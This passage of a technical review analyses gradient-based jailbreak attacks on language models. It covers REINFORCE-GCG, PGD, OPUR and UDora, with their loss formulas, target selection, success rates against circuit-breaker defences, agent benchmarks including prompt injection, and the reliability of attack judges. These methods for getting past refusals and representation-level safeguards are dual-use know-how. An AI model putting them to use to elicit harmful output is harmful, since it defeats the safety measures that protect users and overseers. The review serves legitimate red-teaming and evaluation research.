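| Harmful | none yet | – | 1 | +0.83 |

Early on, the loss is the old affirmative loss plus a term that makes two current refusals less likely, and the judge's scores have little effect. Once the model produces a harmful response, that response gets five times the weight of the seed.

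Geisler and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen attack on Llama 3 8B. In the seventh round, a random sample was harmful and the program kept it. In the seventeenth, the greedy response became harmful too, and after that the random samples also grew more harmful. The seed's probability rose a little and then fell, so the search had moved on to answers unlike the seed. This is a single example, but it is how the method should behave if it adapts to the model.

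### What importance weighting would correct

REINFORCE requires responses to be sampled as often as the model would produce them. The seed and the greedy response violate this requirement because they are included in every round, even if the model would write the seed only once in a billion attempts or the greedy response has a small probability. The random sample comes closer, but a low temperature distorts it too. If the choice between refusing and complying depended on one token, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the chance of compliance from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. The lower temperature is appropriate if the deployed model uses it, but it makes the already sparse rewards even rarer.

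Let $Q$ be the distribution that the responses actually come from. Without a correction, the average of many samples approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[R(y, x)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big],$$

which in general is not the gradient of expected harmfulness. It is the gradient of a weighted log-likelihood in which $Q$ and the judge together decide how much each target counts. Importance weighting restores the right answer by multiplying each term by $P(y \mid \tilde{x}) / Q(y)$. The factor $Q(y)$ then cancels in the average and $P(y \mid \tilde{x})$ takes its place, provided that $Q$ can produce every response that has a positive score.

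Imagine a sampler that oversamples harmful responses but leaves the proportions within each group alone.

| Kind of response | Score | Share under the model | Share under $Q$ | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| Partly harmful | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Fully harmful | 1 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Four samples from $Q$ include a non-refusal about 94 per cent of the time. Their unweighted average score would be 0.35, which is 28 times too high. With the weights it is

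$$0.30 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.20 \times 0.025 \times 1 = 0.0125,$$

as it should be. The noise shrinks too, and 100 weighted samples now estimate the mean as accurately as 5,500 ordinary ones did. Importance weighting can therefore make an estimate both unbiased and cheap, if a suitable $Q$ is available.

The sampler of Geisler and colleagues is not a $Q$ of this kind, because a fixed rule picks three of its four responses, which therefore have no sampling probabilities to divide by. We could pretend that the sampler returns the seed a quarter of the time. But if the model writes the seed with a probability of one in a billion, the seed's importance weight would be four in a billion, and the corrected estimate would practically ignore it. This is right for estimating expected harmfulness, because slightly increasing such a tiny probability adds almost no harm, but it would give the search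 almost no more guidance than it had without the seed.

Geisler and colleagues write that importance sampling could probably remove most of the bias, but that they kept the simpler estimator because it worked well. In an appendix, they add that biasing the sampler seems key to an efficient attack. The second remark is perhaps more informative, because much of what the seed contributes is the bias, which a full correction would remove.

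### Which of the four responses matter

To find out what each response contributes, Geisler and colleagues began with ordinary GCG on Llama 3 8B and added the other responses one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, judged on 128 and 512 tokens of the greedy response.

| Responses in the loss | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 29 | 35 |
| Random sample added | 22 | 36 |
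| Seed extended by the model to full length | 24 | 34 |
| Best harmful response added | 42 | 56 |
| Greedy response added | 66 | 73 |

One random sample brought no clear gain and may have lowered the rate at 128 tokens. Keeping the best harmful response raised the rate at 512 tokens by 22 points, and adding the greedy response raised it by another 17.

The rows may not all describe the same requests. The paper says its ablations use 50 requests, but the first and last rows repeat its main results for 200. Results from 50 requests must be even percentages, which is true of the middle rows but not of the 35 and 73 per cent in the first and last. With 50 requests and one attempt at each, a success rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the differences among the first three rows at 512 tokens are meaningless. The two large steps probably reflect real gains, though their exact size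 is uncertain. The last step also benefits from the evaluation, which scores the greedy response, the same response that the search starts monitoring at that step.

The failure of the random sample seems odd, since REINFORCE is a method of learning from random samples. Part of the reason is that REINFORCE-GCG leaves the random sample out when it ranks candidate prompts, so that one unlucky draw cannot decide the outcome. If the loss contains only the seed and a random sample, the ranking is close to that of ordinary GCG, and the sample can affect only which token replacements the program tries. The random sample may be useful mainly for finding harmful responses, as in the plotted attack, where it supplied the first one. But the program loses such a response after one round unless it stores it.

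The search seems to depend less on the policy gradient than on the choice of targets. In another test on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues proposed token replacements at random and used the REINFORCE loss only to pick the best candidate. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Proposals from the affirmative gradient also worked well when ranked by the REINFORCE loss, which they attribute to the many candidates GCG tries in each round. The seed also matters. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, replacing the standard opening with one from AdvPrefix raised the success rate of REINFORCE-GCG from 23 to 48 per cent, whereas an unbiased estimate would have the same average whichever seed the tester supplied.

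REINFORCE-GCG is therefore better described as adaptive target selection than as REINFORCE proper. In each round, the judge's scores determine which responses the search should make more likely and which less likely, and REINFORCE provides the formula for the weights. The judge and the model's own output still affect the search, which they don't in the affirmative attack. Geisler and colleagues report that further random samples made little difference once they accounted for the extra computation, but every row of the table includes the seed, so the results don't show that random sampling alone fails.

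### The harmfulness-reweighted distribution

If choosing targets is most of the method, it would help to know which targets are the right ones. Importance sampling has a standard answer. The best $Q$ for estimating the mean score draws each response in proportion to its probability times its score:

$$Q^*(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y, x)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}.$$

This is the harmfulness-reweighted distribution. It favours responses that are both likely and harmful, and exists whenever the expected harmfulness is above zero. In the running example, refusals get zero probability, the partly harmful group gets $0.0075 / 0.0125 = 0.6$, and the fully harmful group gets $0.005 / 0.0125 = 0.4$. A partly harmful response then has an importance weight of 0.025 and a score of 0.5, and a fully harmful one has a weight of 0.0125 and a score of 1. Both products are 0.0125, so a single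 draw would give the exact mean, but computing the weights requires already knowing that mean.

The same distribution is the centrepiece of *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, the October 2026 paper on attacking agents. In it Xu and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q^*}\big[\nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

On the left is the gradient of the logarithm of expected harmfulness. On the right is the average gradient that an ordinary likelihood attack would follow if it drew its target responses from $Q^*$. The proof takes one line:

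$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\mathbb{E}[R]} = \sum_y \frac{P(y \mid \tilde{x})\, R(y, x)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_y Q^*(y \mid \tilde{x})\, \nabla \log P(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

The first step is the derivative of a logarithm, the second is the log-derivative identity, and the third is the definition of $Q^*$. For the running example, let $g_{\text{part}}$ and $g_{\text{full}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability within the two harmful groups. Then

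$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[R] = 0.6\, g_{\text{part}} + 0.4\, g_{\text{full}}, \qquad \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = 0.0075\, g_{\text{part}} + 0.005\, g_{\text{full}}.$$

The two gradients point the same way, and the first is 80 times as long. Although the partly harmful responses are only half as harmful as the fully harmful ones, they have more influence because they are three times as common.

For a single request the extra length changes nothing in GCG, which only ranks replacements. It does matter when one suffix has to work on several requests and the search adds up their logarithms. A request with an expected harmfulness of 0.5 then has its gradient multiplied by 2, and one with 0.0125 by 80, so the search concentrates on the requests where it rarely succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in training, and connects it with repeated attempts. If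 $q$ is the probability of success, then

$$\nabla \log q = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\big[1 - (1-q)^k\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. Raising $\log q$ therefore raises that chance for every $k$ at once, with less weight on larger $k$.

For yes/no scores, the theorem was already known. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about training models on problems with a correct answer, proves that the gradient of the log success probability is the average gradient over successful attempts only. It credits Davis and Recht with a similar observation in 2025. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this by averaging the log-probability gradients of the successful samples. Xu and colleagues extend the identity to graded scores and to the gradient with respect to a prompt. The HarmBench judge's scores are nearly always close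 to 0 or 1, so the yes/no version would often be a good approximation there, because $Q^*$ is then roughly the model's own distribution restricted to its harmful responses.

### What the theorem unifies and where it stops

Likelihood attacks and expected-harmfulness attacks differ only in where their targets come from. The affirmative attack replaces $Q^*$ with a distribution that always returns the same opening, and AdvPrefix replaces it with a few better openings. The harmful response that Geisler and colleagues keep in their loss roughly approximates a draw from $Q^*$, since the program selects for harmfulness and, among clearly harmful responses, for length or probability. This may be why keeping that response helped so much.

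The formula has no term that pushes the model away from refusals, because refusals have no weight under $Q^*$. On average, no such term is needed, because probabilities sum to one and making harmful responses more likely makes the others less likely.

The equality holds at a fixed prompt, but $Q^*$ depends on the prompt, so the old targets are slightly out of date once the search changes a token. Suppose a search kept the original $Q^*$ throughout and could shape the model's responses at will. It would reach the optimum of its objective by matching the targets exactly, with 60 per cent of responses partly harmful and 40 per cent fully harmful. It would then stop at an expected harmfulness of 0.7, although 1 was possible. Recomputing $Q^*$ at that point would shift the target shares to 43 and 57 per cent, and the search could continue.

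Outdated targets still give a guarantee for a change of any size. For a new prompt $\tilde{x}'$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}'}[R]}{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}[R]} \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q^*(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[\log P(y \mid \tilde{x}') - \log P(y \mid \tilde{x})\big].$$

If swapping a token raises the average log-likelihood of the targets by 0.1, expected harmfulness rises by at least 10.5 per cent. The signed sum in REINFORCE-GCG has no such guarantee, because a candidate can score well only by suppressing one wording of a refusal. But the guarantee applies to the average over all of $Q^*$, which a few samples can estimate poorly.

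Even a handful of targets is hard to draw from $Q^*$. The obvious method is to sample a response from the model and accept it with a probability equal to its score. In the running example this accepts one response in 80, and if only one in a million were harmful, it would take about a million responses per target. As Xu and colleagues say, $Q^*$ itself avoids the early phase in which the model's samples are almost all benign, but trying to reach it by sampling from the model runs into the same refusals. They acknowledge that direct sampling is difficult when harmful responses are rare.

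OPUR, the practical attack, therefore builds its targets around an action the tester chooses in advance. It inserts the action's name into the agent's sampled responses where the model already gives it a relatively high probability, then keeps the edited texts that fit best as targets for the suffix search. The procedure doesn't use a harmfulness score.

One can still relate OPUR to the theorem by scoring a response 1 if it contains the chosen action and 0 otherwise. $Q^*$ would then be the distribution of responses in which the agent takes that action on its own. But an edited response is not a draw from $Q^*$. A response that really led to the action might differ from the edited one starting with the first sentence, and OPUR has no importance weights to correct for this.

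OPUR's success rates on agent benchmarks are therefore evidence about the surrogate, and poor rates would not count against the theorem. They also test something fairly narrow, because UDora, an earlier attack and one of the baselines, already inserted a predefined action into the agent's own responses, and OPUR takes its loss for ranking candidates from UDora. OPUR mainly adds a random choice of positions and a screening of the edited texts. Testing whether $Q^*$ supplies better targets would require drawing from it by rejection sampling, on a model that complies often enough to make this practical, and comparing those draws with constructed targets in the same search.

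## What changing the objective did in experiments

GCG and PGD accept any loss, so a tester can change the objective without changing the search. Geisler and colleagues did this with HarmBench's 200 standard requests, which exclude requests for copyrighted text and requests that come with a document. They ran each search on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, once with the affirmative-response loss and once with the REINFORCE loss, using the same number of rounds for both losses. They took the other search settings from earlier work and did not tune them for the new loss or for particular models. They made one attempt per request, and HarmBench's main judge then evaluated up to 512 tokens of the model's greedy response. The table gives success rates in per cent.

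| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

The REINFORCE loss did better in all ten comparisons. Averaged over the five models, it raised the success rate of GCG from 55 to 80 per cent and that of PGD from 54 to 70. With 200 requests, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of roughly three to five points, so chance cannot explain most of the gains. Chance could explain the gain on Llama 2 with PGD, where the new loss succeeded on only about ten more requests.

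The abstract's claim that the new objective doubles the success rate on Llama 3 holds for GCG, but GCG with the old loss is a weak baseline on this model. Switching from GCG to PGD with the old loss raised the success rate by 22 points, to 57 per cent. Changing the loss and keeping GCG raised it by 38 points. The comparison between the two searches is uneven because PGD could change text on both sides of the request, while GCG could change only a suffix. On Llama 2, by contrast, PGD does much worse than GCG with either loss.

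Baselines also vary a great deal between papers. According to *Sockpuppetting* (2026), published success rates for plain GCG on Llama 2 7B range from 23.7 to 88 per cent on the same set of requests. The paper suggests that randomness in the search may be the cause, though differences in judges and settings probably contribute. A gain measured within one study is therefore more informative than either of the success rates being compared. Even within a study, one attempt per request does not show how much the result would change if the whole experiment were repeated.

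### Where the gains were small

Vicuna had little room for improvement, so its nine-point gain with GCG understates the effect. The percentage reduction in failures relative to the old loss is a fairer way to compare models. With GCG, the new objective reduced failures by a net 64 to 72 per cent on Vicuna and the two Gemma models, 58 per cent on Llama 3 and 35 per cent on Llama 2. With PGD, the net reduction ranged from 65 per cent on the larger Gemma model to 6 per cent on Llama 2.

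Both searches succeed least often against Llama 2. When Zhu and colleagues labelled failed attacks by hand, they found that Llama 2 mostly refused, while a newer Gemma model usually complied in some useless way. The REINFORCE loss can help most when a model complies uselessly, because it distinguishes useless answers from harmful ones. Against a model that only refuses, it amounts to the affirmative loss plus a push away from the current refusals until the search finds a harmful response.

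The PGD results on Llama 2 fit this explanation. The search barely improved the score it was optimising. Its own reward judge classed 26 per cent of the attacks as successful, up from 20 per cent with the affirmative loss. The judge's mistakes cannot be the main problem, because the search did not get far enough to exploit them. GCG did much better with the REINFORCE loss on the same model, so a good objective doesn't make up for a search that rarely reaches harmful responses.

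### Text that the search never scored

During the search, the judge scores at most 128 tokens of a response, but the final test uses up to 512. The longer test is a modest check on whether the attack produces a harmful response or only a harmful-looking start. With REINFORCE-GCG, the average success rate was 81 per cent at 128 tokens and 80 per cent at 512, which Geisler and colleagues call almost flawless generalisation.

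Some individual models changed more than the average did. With the new loss, the rate fell from 63 to 56 per cent on Llama 2 and from 100 to 95 per cent on Vicuna when the judge scored more of the response. With the affirmative loss, no model's rate fell, and the average rose from 50 to 55 per cent. The new loss's advantage therefore shrank from 31 points at the length it was optimised for to 25 points at the longer one. This drop is small but consistent with the search having slightly overfitted to the first 128 tokens.

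Evaluating longer responses does not test the judge's reliability, and in the GCG experiments the same judge provided both the rewards and the final evaluations. The PGD experiments provide a partial check because they used a separate judge for the rewards. At 128 tokens, the average gain was 18 points according to the reward judge but only half that according to the main judge. At 512 tokens, the gain according to the main judge was 16 points. Most of the measured improvement therefore remains under a different judge if the responses are long enough.

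Llama 3 is the odd case. With PGD, the new loss raised the attack success rate by only one point under the reward judge, and lowered it from 55 to 48 per cent under the main judge at 128 tokens. At 512 tokens, however, the success rate under the main judge was 69 per cent with the new loss and 57 with the old. The extra harm must have come late in the responses, in text that had no influence on the search. Geisler and colleagues observed that models sometimes refuse in their first sentences and then provide the answer anyway, which may have happened here. The gain at 512 tokens is hard to credit to the new objective, because the quantity it optimises hardly improved.

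### The 50 per cent against circuit breakers

The best-known number in the paper concerns a defended version of Llama 3. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Three members of that team had also worked on GCG. Their defence acts on the model's internal representations, the vectors that it computes at each layer from the text so far. Training starts from a finished chat model and keeps a frozen copy for comparison. On harmful text, it pushes the representations away from those of the copy, and on harmless text it holds them close. If $h$ is a representation in the model under training and $h_0$ the corresponding one in the copy, the loss has the form

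$$\ell_{\text{CB}} = a\,\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big)}_{\text{on harmful text}} + b\,\underbrace{\lVert h - h_0 \rVert}_{\text{on harmless text}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so training stops pushing once the harmful representations have nothing in common with the old ones. A model trained like this tends to fall into nonsense when it begins a harmful answer, and in principle it should do so whatever prompt led it there. Its designers reported that unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8 per cent of the time on average, as *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) recounts.

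Against this model, ordinary GCG succeeded on 2 per cent of the requests and REINFORCE-GCG on 23 per cent. But in the abstract in the conference proceedings, Geisler and colleagues report an increase from 2 to 50 per cent, and they repeat the figure without qualification in their lay summary for the conference website.

The 2 and 50 per cent figures differ in two ways besides the loss. For the 50 per cent figure, the seed response was the most harmful response that an earlier attack had drawn from undefended Llama 3 for the same request, instead of the standard opening. Such a response exists only where an earlier attack succeeded, so that figure also covers only a subset of the requests.

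These effects can be separated if the subset consists of the requests on which REINFORCE-GCG had beaten undefended Llama 3 with the standard opening, about 146 of the 200. Ordinary GCG had about four successes in total against the defended model, so its rate on the subset is at most about 3 per cent, and choosing easier requests did little for it. REINFORCE-GCG with the standard opening had about 46 successes, so its rate on the subset is at most 32 per cent. The better seeds therefore account for at least 18 of the 50 points, and the new loss for most of the rest. Over all 200 requests, the 73 successes on the subset would come to about 37 per cent even if every other attack failed.

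A cleaner comparison in the paper's appendix uses openings from AdvPrefix, chosen to suit undefended Llama 3, and does not restrict the results to a subset. Success rates are again in per cent at 512 tokens.

| Model | Affirmative loss, standard opening | Affirmative loss, AdvPrefix opening | REINFORCE loss, standard opening | REINFORCE loss, AdvPrefix opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 70 | 73 | 81 |
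| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 14 | 23 | 48 |

In the main text, Geisler and colleagues compare AdvPrefix's 14 per cent with their own 50 per cent. When both methods use the same openings and, apparently, the same requests, the figures are 14 and 48 per cent. That gap is nearly as large and much easier to interpret.

On undefended Llama 3, the table shows a smaller advantage for the new objective than the headline result does. The old loss with a better opening reached 70 per cent, and the new loss with the old opening reached 73, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding REINFORCE to the better opening gained only 11 more points. With circuit breakers, however, the better opening alone added 12 points, the new loss alone added 21, and the two together added 46. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the opening has to be easy enough to make likely. The standard opening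 may be too far from anything the defended model would say for the search to get started, while a search with a well-chosen opening but no feedback from the judge has no way to avoid the point where the answer breaks down.

It is uncertain how harmful the successful responses were. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often begins to stutter late in a response, as one would expect if the defence were partly working. Under a yes/no verdict, a response that breaks down halfway still counts as a full success if the judge finds the first half harmful enough.

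Other attacks leave little doubt that the original 2 per cent was due more to GCG's weakness than to the defence's strength. Schwinn and Geisler had attacked the defence in 2024, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, by changing the model's input vectors directly, which no user of a chat interface can do. Geisler and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with that work. *A Representation Engineering Perspective* used Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates over several turns of conversation, on ten harmful goals. An automatic scorer counted 54.2 per cent of the conversations with the defended model as successes, only slightly fewer than with the original model. The researchers found the scorer unreliable and checked only five successful attacks by hand. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues later succeeded on every HarmBench request.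 By that standard, even the 50 per cent was a considerable underestimate of the model's vulnerability.

### Better proposals or better selection?

GCG uses the loss both to propose token replacements and to choose among the resulting candidates. To separate the two uses, Geisler and colleagues ran variants of GCG on Llama 3 with 50 requests. They proposed replacements at random, from the affirmative gradient or from the REINFORCE gradient, and selected the best candidate by either the affirmative loss or the REINFORCE loss.

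Random proposals did worst under both selection rules, so the gradients do carry some information. The REINFORCE gradient also seemed to help when candidates were selected using the affirmative loss. But the selection rule mattered more than the researchers had expected. Even random proposals beat ordinary GCG when they were ranked by the REINFORCE loss. The affirmative gradient was good enough under the same ranking, which Geisler and colleagues call perhaps their most surprising result.

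The evidence that the REINFORCE gradient itself helps is weaker than it looks, because every run that used the REINFORCE loss to propose or select candidates also used it to pick the final prompt from all the rounds. This includes the run with REINFORCE proposals and affirmative selection, but not ordinary GCG. A gain of a few points in that run over ordinary GCG could therefore come entirely from how the final prompt was picked.

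This result fits the theory poorly, since the log-derivative identity justifies only the use of the gradient, yet much of the improvement came from the ranking. A likely reason is that the new loss ranks candidates on better evidence, namely judge-scored texts that come mostly from the model under attack. A crude formula applied to such texts may well select better prompts than an exact formula applied to a stock phrase.

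If so, the objective could also improve searches that do not use gradients. Geisler and colleagues mention several, and see a link to Best-of-N jailbreaking, a 2024 method that tries many random variations of a prompt. To use the objective, such searches would still need the probability that the model assigns to a given response, which a tester can compute for an open model but often cannot obtain for a closed one.

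### What a round costs

REINFORCE-GCG takes much more computation than ordinary GCG. Ordinary GCG needs no new text from the model, whereas REINFORCE-GCG generates and judges responses in every round and then scores candidates on longer texts. The table shows how many seconds a round took when Geisler and colleagues timed both methods on Llama 3 with one H100 data-centre GPU.

| Part of the round | Ordinary GCG | REINFORCE-GCG, short harmless responses | REINFORCE-GCG, long harmful responses |
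|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | – | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Computing the gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Judging | – | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ranking candidates | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Total | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13.2 |

Each round takes longer as the attack succeeds. While the model gives brief refusals, a round takes twice as long as before. When the refusals are long, it takes about 6.4 seconds. Once the responses are harmful, the program compares all the candidates on up to 128 tokens, which takes up two thirds of the time. The judge takes up little of the time throughout.

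In a separate runtime experiment, a round of REINFORCE-GCG took on average 9.4 times as long as a round of GCG, and a round of REINFORCE-PGD took 33.3 times as long as a round of PGD. The slowdown is larger for PGD because it needs new responses after every update, whereas GCG uses one set of responses to rank hundreds of candidates. Ordinary PGD is also very fast, so generating responses takes up most of REINFORCE-PGD's runtime.

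The success rates on the 200 requests come from searches with equal numbers of rounds, but those using the new loss took several times as much computing time. This kind of comparison is common. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also gives its main baselines the same number of rounds, but it reports the best of four openings for AdvPrefix, so equal rounds do not mean equal computation there either.

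Geisler and colleagues addressed the problem by running ordinary GCG for ten times as many rounds as usual and plotting success against time, using 50 requests on two models. On Llama 3, the REINFORCE attacks had higher success rates than ordinary GCG at most points in time, and on the smaller Gemma model REINFORCE-PGD did particularly well. Running GCG longer on the old loss evidently didn't match the gains from the new one, as one would expect if the old loss measures the wrong thing.

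That comparison favours the new methods in two ways. First, the REINFORCE-PGD curves show success rates from the judge whose score the attack was optimising. In the main experiment on the same Gemma model, 96 per cent of attacks at 128 tokens succeeded according to that judge, but only 70 per cent according to the independent judge. Second, the comparison leaves out ordinary PGD, which needs the least compute of the searches and reached 57 per cent on Llama 3 with the old loss.

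AdvPrefix is another alternative that uses little compute. Choosing its openings took about five minutes per request on two GPUs. At the measured speed, a standard 500-round run of ordinary GCG adds about 11 minutes on one GPU, for a total of roughly 21 GPU-minutes. REINFORCE-GCG needs between 22 minutes and nearly two hours for the same number of rounds. For undefended Llama 3, where the success rates were 70 and 73 per cent, a better fixed opening looks like the more efficient choice. The extra compute is easier to justify against circuit breakers, where the fixed opening reached only 14 per cent.

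### Agents and randomly sampled responses

The attack is meant to maximise an average over all responses, but the HarmBench test scores only the greedy one. A success rate of 73 per cent on Llama 3 therefore does not mean that 73 per cent of randomly sampled responses would be harmful.

Tests on agents by Xu and colleagues in October 2026 are closer to ordinary use in this respect, because they scored one randomly sampled run of the agent for each attack. Their three benchmarks also focus more on what the model does than on what it writes. AgentHarm gives an agent openly harmful tasks with several steps. In InjecAgent, an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the attack tries to make the agent pick the wrong product. The table gives average success rates in per cent. For UDora, the earlier attack that works an action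 into the agent's own responses, it shows the better of two versions.

| Benchmark and model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | UDora | OPUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| AgentHarm, Ministral 8B | 89.2 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 47 | 46 | 49 |
| InjecAgent, Ministral 8B | 31 | 38 | 28 | 40 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
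| WebShop, Ministral 8B | 6.7 | 6.7 | 28.3 | 36.7 |

REINFORCE-GCG beat GCG in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. These results are useful independent support because other researchers ran the attack, on other models and tasks and without greedy decoding. However, the gains are mostly smaller than on HarmBench, and they nearly vanish on WebShop. All the successes on Llama 3.1 were in one of the four attack categories, price mismatch, and judging by the percentages, there were only four successes in total.

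Against agents, OPUR had a higher success rate than the expected harmfulness objective in every row, and UDora had a higher rate on AgentHarm and WebShop. Both methods directly target the name of a tool or product, which is sensible when one particular action counts as success. Expected harmfulness is designed for cases where many different texts would count as success.

OPUR's lead also depends on how many agent runs it samples for each update. The table shows its results with three runs, except for Ministral on AgentHarm, where one was enough. When Xu and colleagues limited it to one run, its success rate on Llama 3.1 fell to 56.8 per cent on AgentHarm, 46 on InjecAgent and 5 on WebShop. The last two are slightly below REINFORCE-GCG's results, and on InjecAgent with Ministral, OPUR was clearly behind, at 30 per cent against 38. REINFORCE-GCG kept its original sampling scheme throughout.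 Part of OPUR's advantage therefore comes from sampling more of the model's output before each change to the prompt, which supports distributional attacks in general. Geisler and colleagues, however, found that more random samples made little difference to their loss once they accounted for the extra computation.

### Newer and larger models

The models in the original experiments and the two that Xu and colleagues attacked all date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than about 8 billion parameters. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes REINFORCE-GCG in a study of models ranging from Llama 2 to the more recent but very small Gemma 3 1B. It removes one weakness of the original GCG experiments by using the HarmBench judge to guide the attack and a different judge, StrongREJECT, to grade the results.

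*Claudini* (2026) compares attack methods on five models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where lower is better. The scores are not success rates but appear to be losses for making a model produce a prescribed text. GCG averages 4.43 and REINFORCE-GCG 15.73, among the worst of the methods listed. If the scores are such losses, REINFORCE-GCG should do badly, because it was deliberately designed to optimise something other than the prescribed text, and its average does not show that it is a weaker attack.

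No one seems to have published a test of either REINFORCE attack on a substantially larger model. The computation required may be one reason, since every round requires the model to generate text and then score hundreds of candidates on it. For plain GCG, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates, judged by GPT-4o, of 62.6 per cent on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, 39.9 per cent on a Llama model with one billion and 4.0 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion. The paper concludes that larger models are more robust to direct gradient-based attacks, but the three models come from different developers and differ in safety training as well as size. Ordinary GCG also succeeded only 2 per cent of the time against a model with circuit breakers that a stronger attack broke completely, so the 4 per cent rate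 does not establish whether GPT-OSS-20B is robust.

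## How a judge decides that an attack succeeded

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that a judge labels successful. One attack can score higher than another because it elicits more harmful output, or because the judge makes more mistakes in its favour. Results also differ because judges use different definitions of success. Three definitions are common in work on adversarial prompts, and their results differ most on the odd, half-compliant text that attacks often produce.

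### Refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a rubric

Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a fixed list of refusals. It takes almost no computation and always gives the same result on the same text, but it checks only whether those phrases are absent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates can change this success rate by up to 30 per cent, and that earlier papers had used different numbers. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens.

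Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the main HarmBench judge to classify whether a response carries out the requested behaviour. A clear attempt is enough, even if the response contains faulty code. Otherwise, a weak model would look safe just because it is incompetent. They also compared classifiers on three difficult cases: refusals followed by the requested content, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many classifiers in use at the time did badly on these cases.

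In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful goal. Their judge is a language model that follows a rubric, which *DARWIN* later adopted. The rubric gives refusals 0 and scores other responses up to 1 for being specific and convincing. They also trained a smaller judge, a Gemma 2B model, on about 15,000 responses labelled by the first judge. Studies that need a yes/no verdict usually count scores above 0.5 as successes.

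The table shows what each criterion should give if the judge applies it correctly.

| Response | Keyword matching | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening, then nothing of substance | Success | Failure | Close to 0 |
| Refusal, then a full answer | Failure | Success | High, unless the judge classes it as a refusal |
| Garbled text | Success | Failure | Close to 0 |
| Detailed answer that would not work | Success | Success | High if it looks convincing |

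Keyword matching inherently gets the first three cases wrong. The other two criteria handle them in principle, but Zhu and colleagues found that real judges accept many incomplete or insincere answers. Whether the case in the last row counts as a success depends on how success is defined. The StrongREJECT rubric has no separate question about accuracy, so a plausible falsehood can score well.

### Agreement with human labels

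To compare judges with people, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses from four models, using 17 jailbreak methods from social media and earlier papers. Five paid labellers rated how harmful each response was, and the researchers used the median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, as the ground truth. One of the models, Dolphin, had its safety training removed, which ensured the set contained enough harmful responses.

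| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labellers' ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Keyword matching scored lower than a random ranking would on average, as it tended to rank highest the attacks that the labellers ranked lowest.

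Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models refusing also tended to make these two models' answers worse. An attack can therefore remove both the refusal and much of the model's competence, and a judge that checks only for refusals will count the result as a success.

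The average errors were low partly because many of the responses were easy to score. On responses that people rated above zero, the average error rose to 0.20 for the rubric and 0.24 for both HarmBench and the small StrongREJECT model. The team that designed StrongREJECT also ran the comparison.

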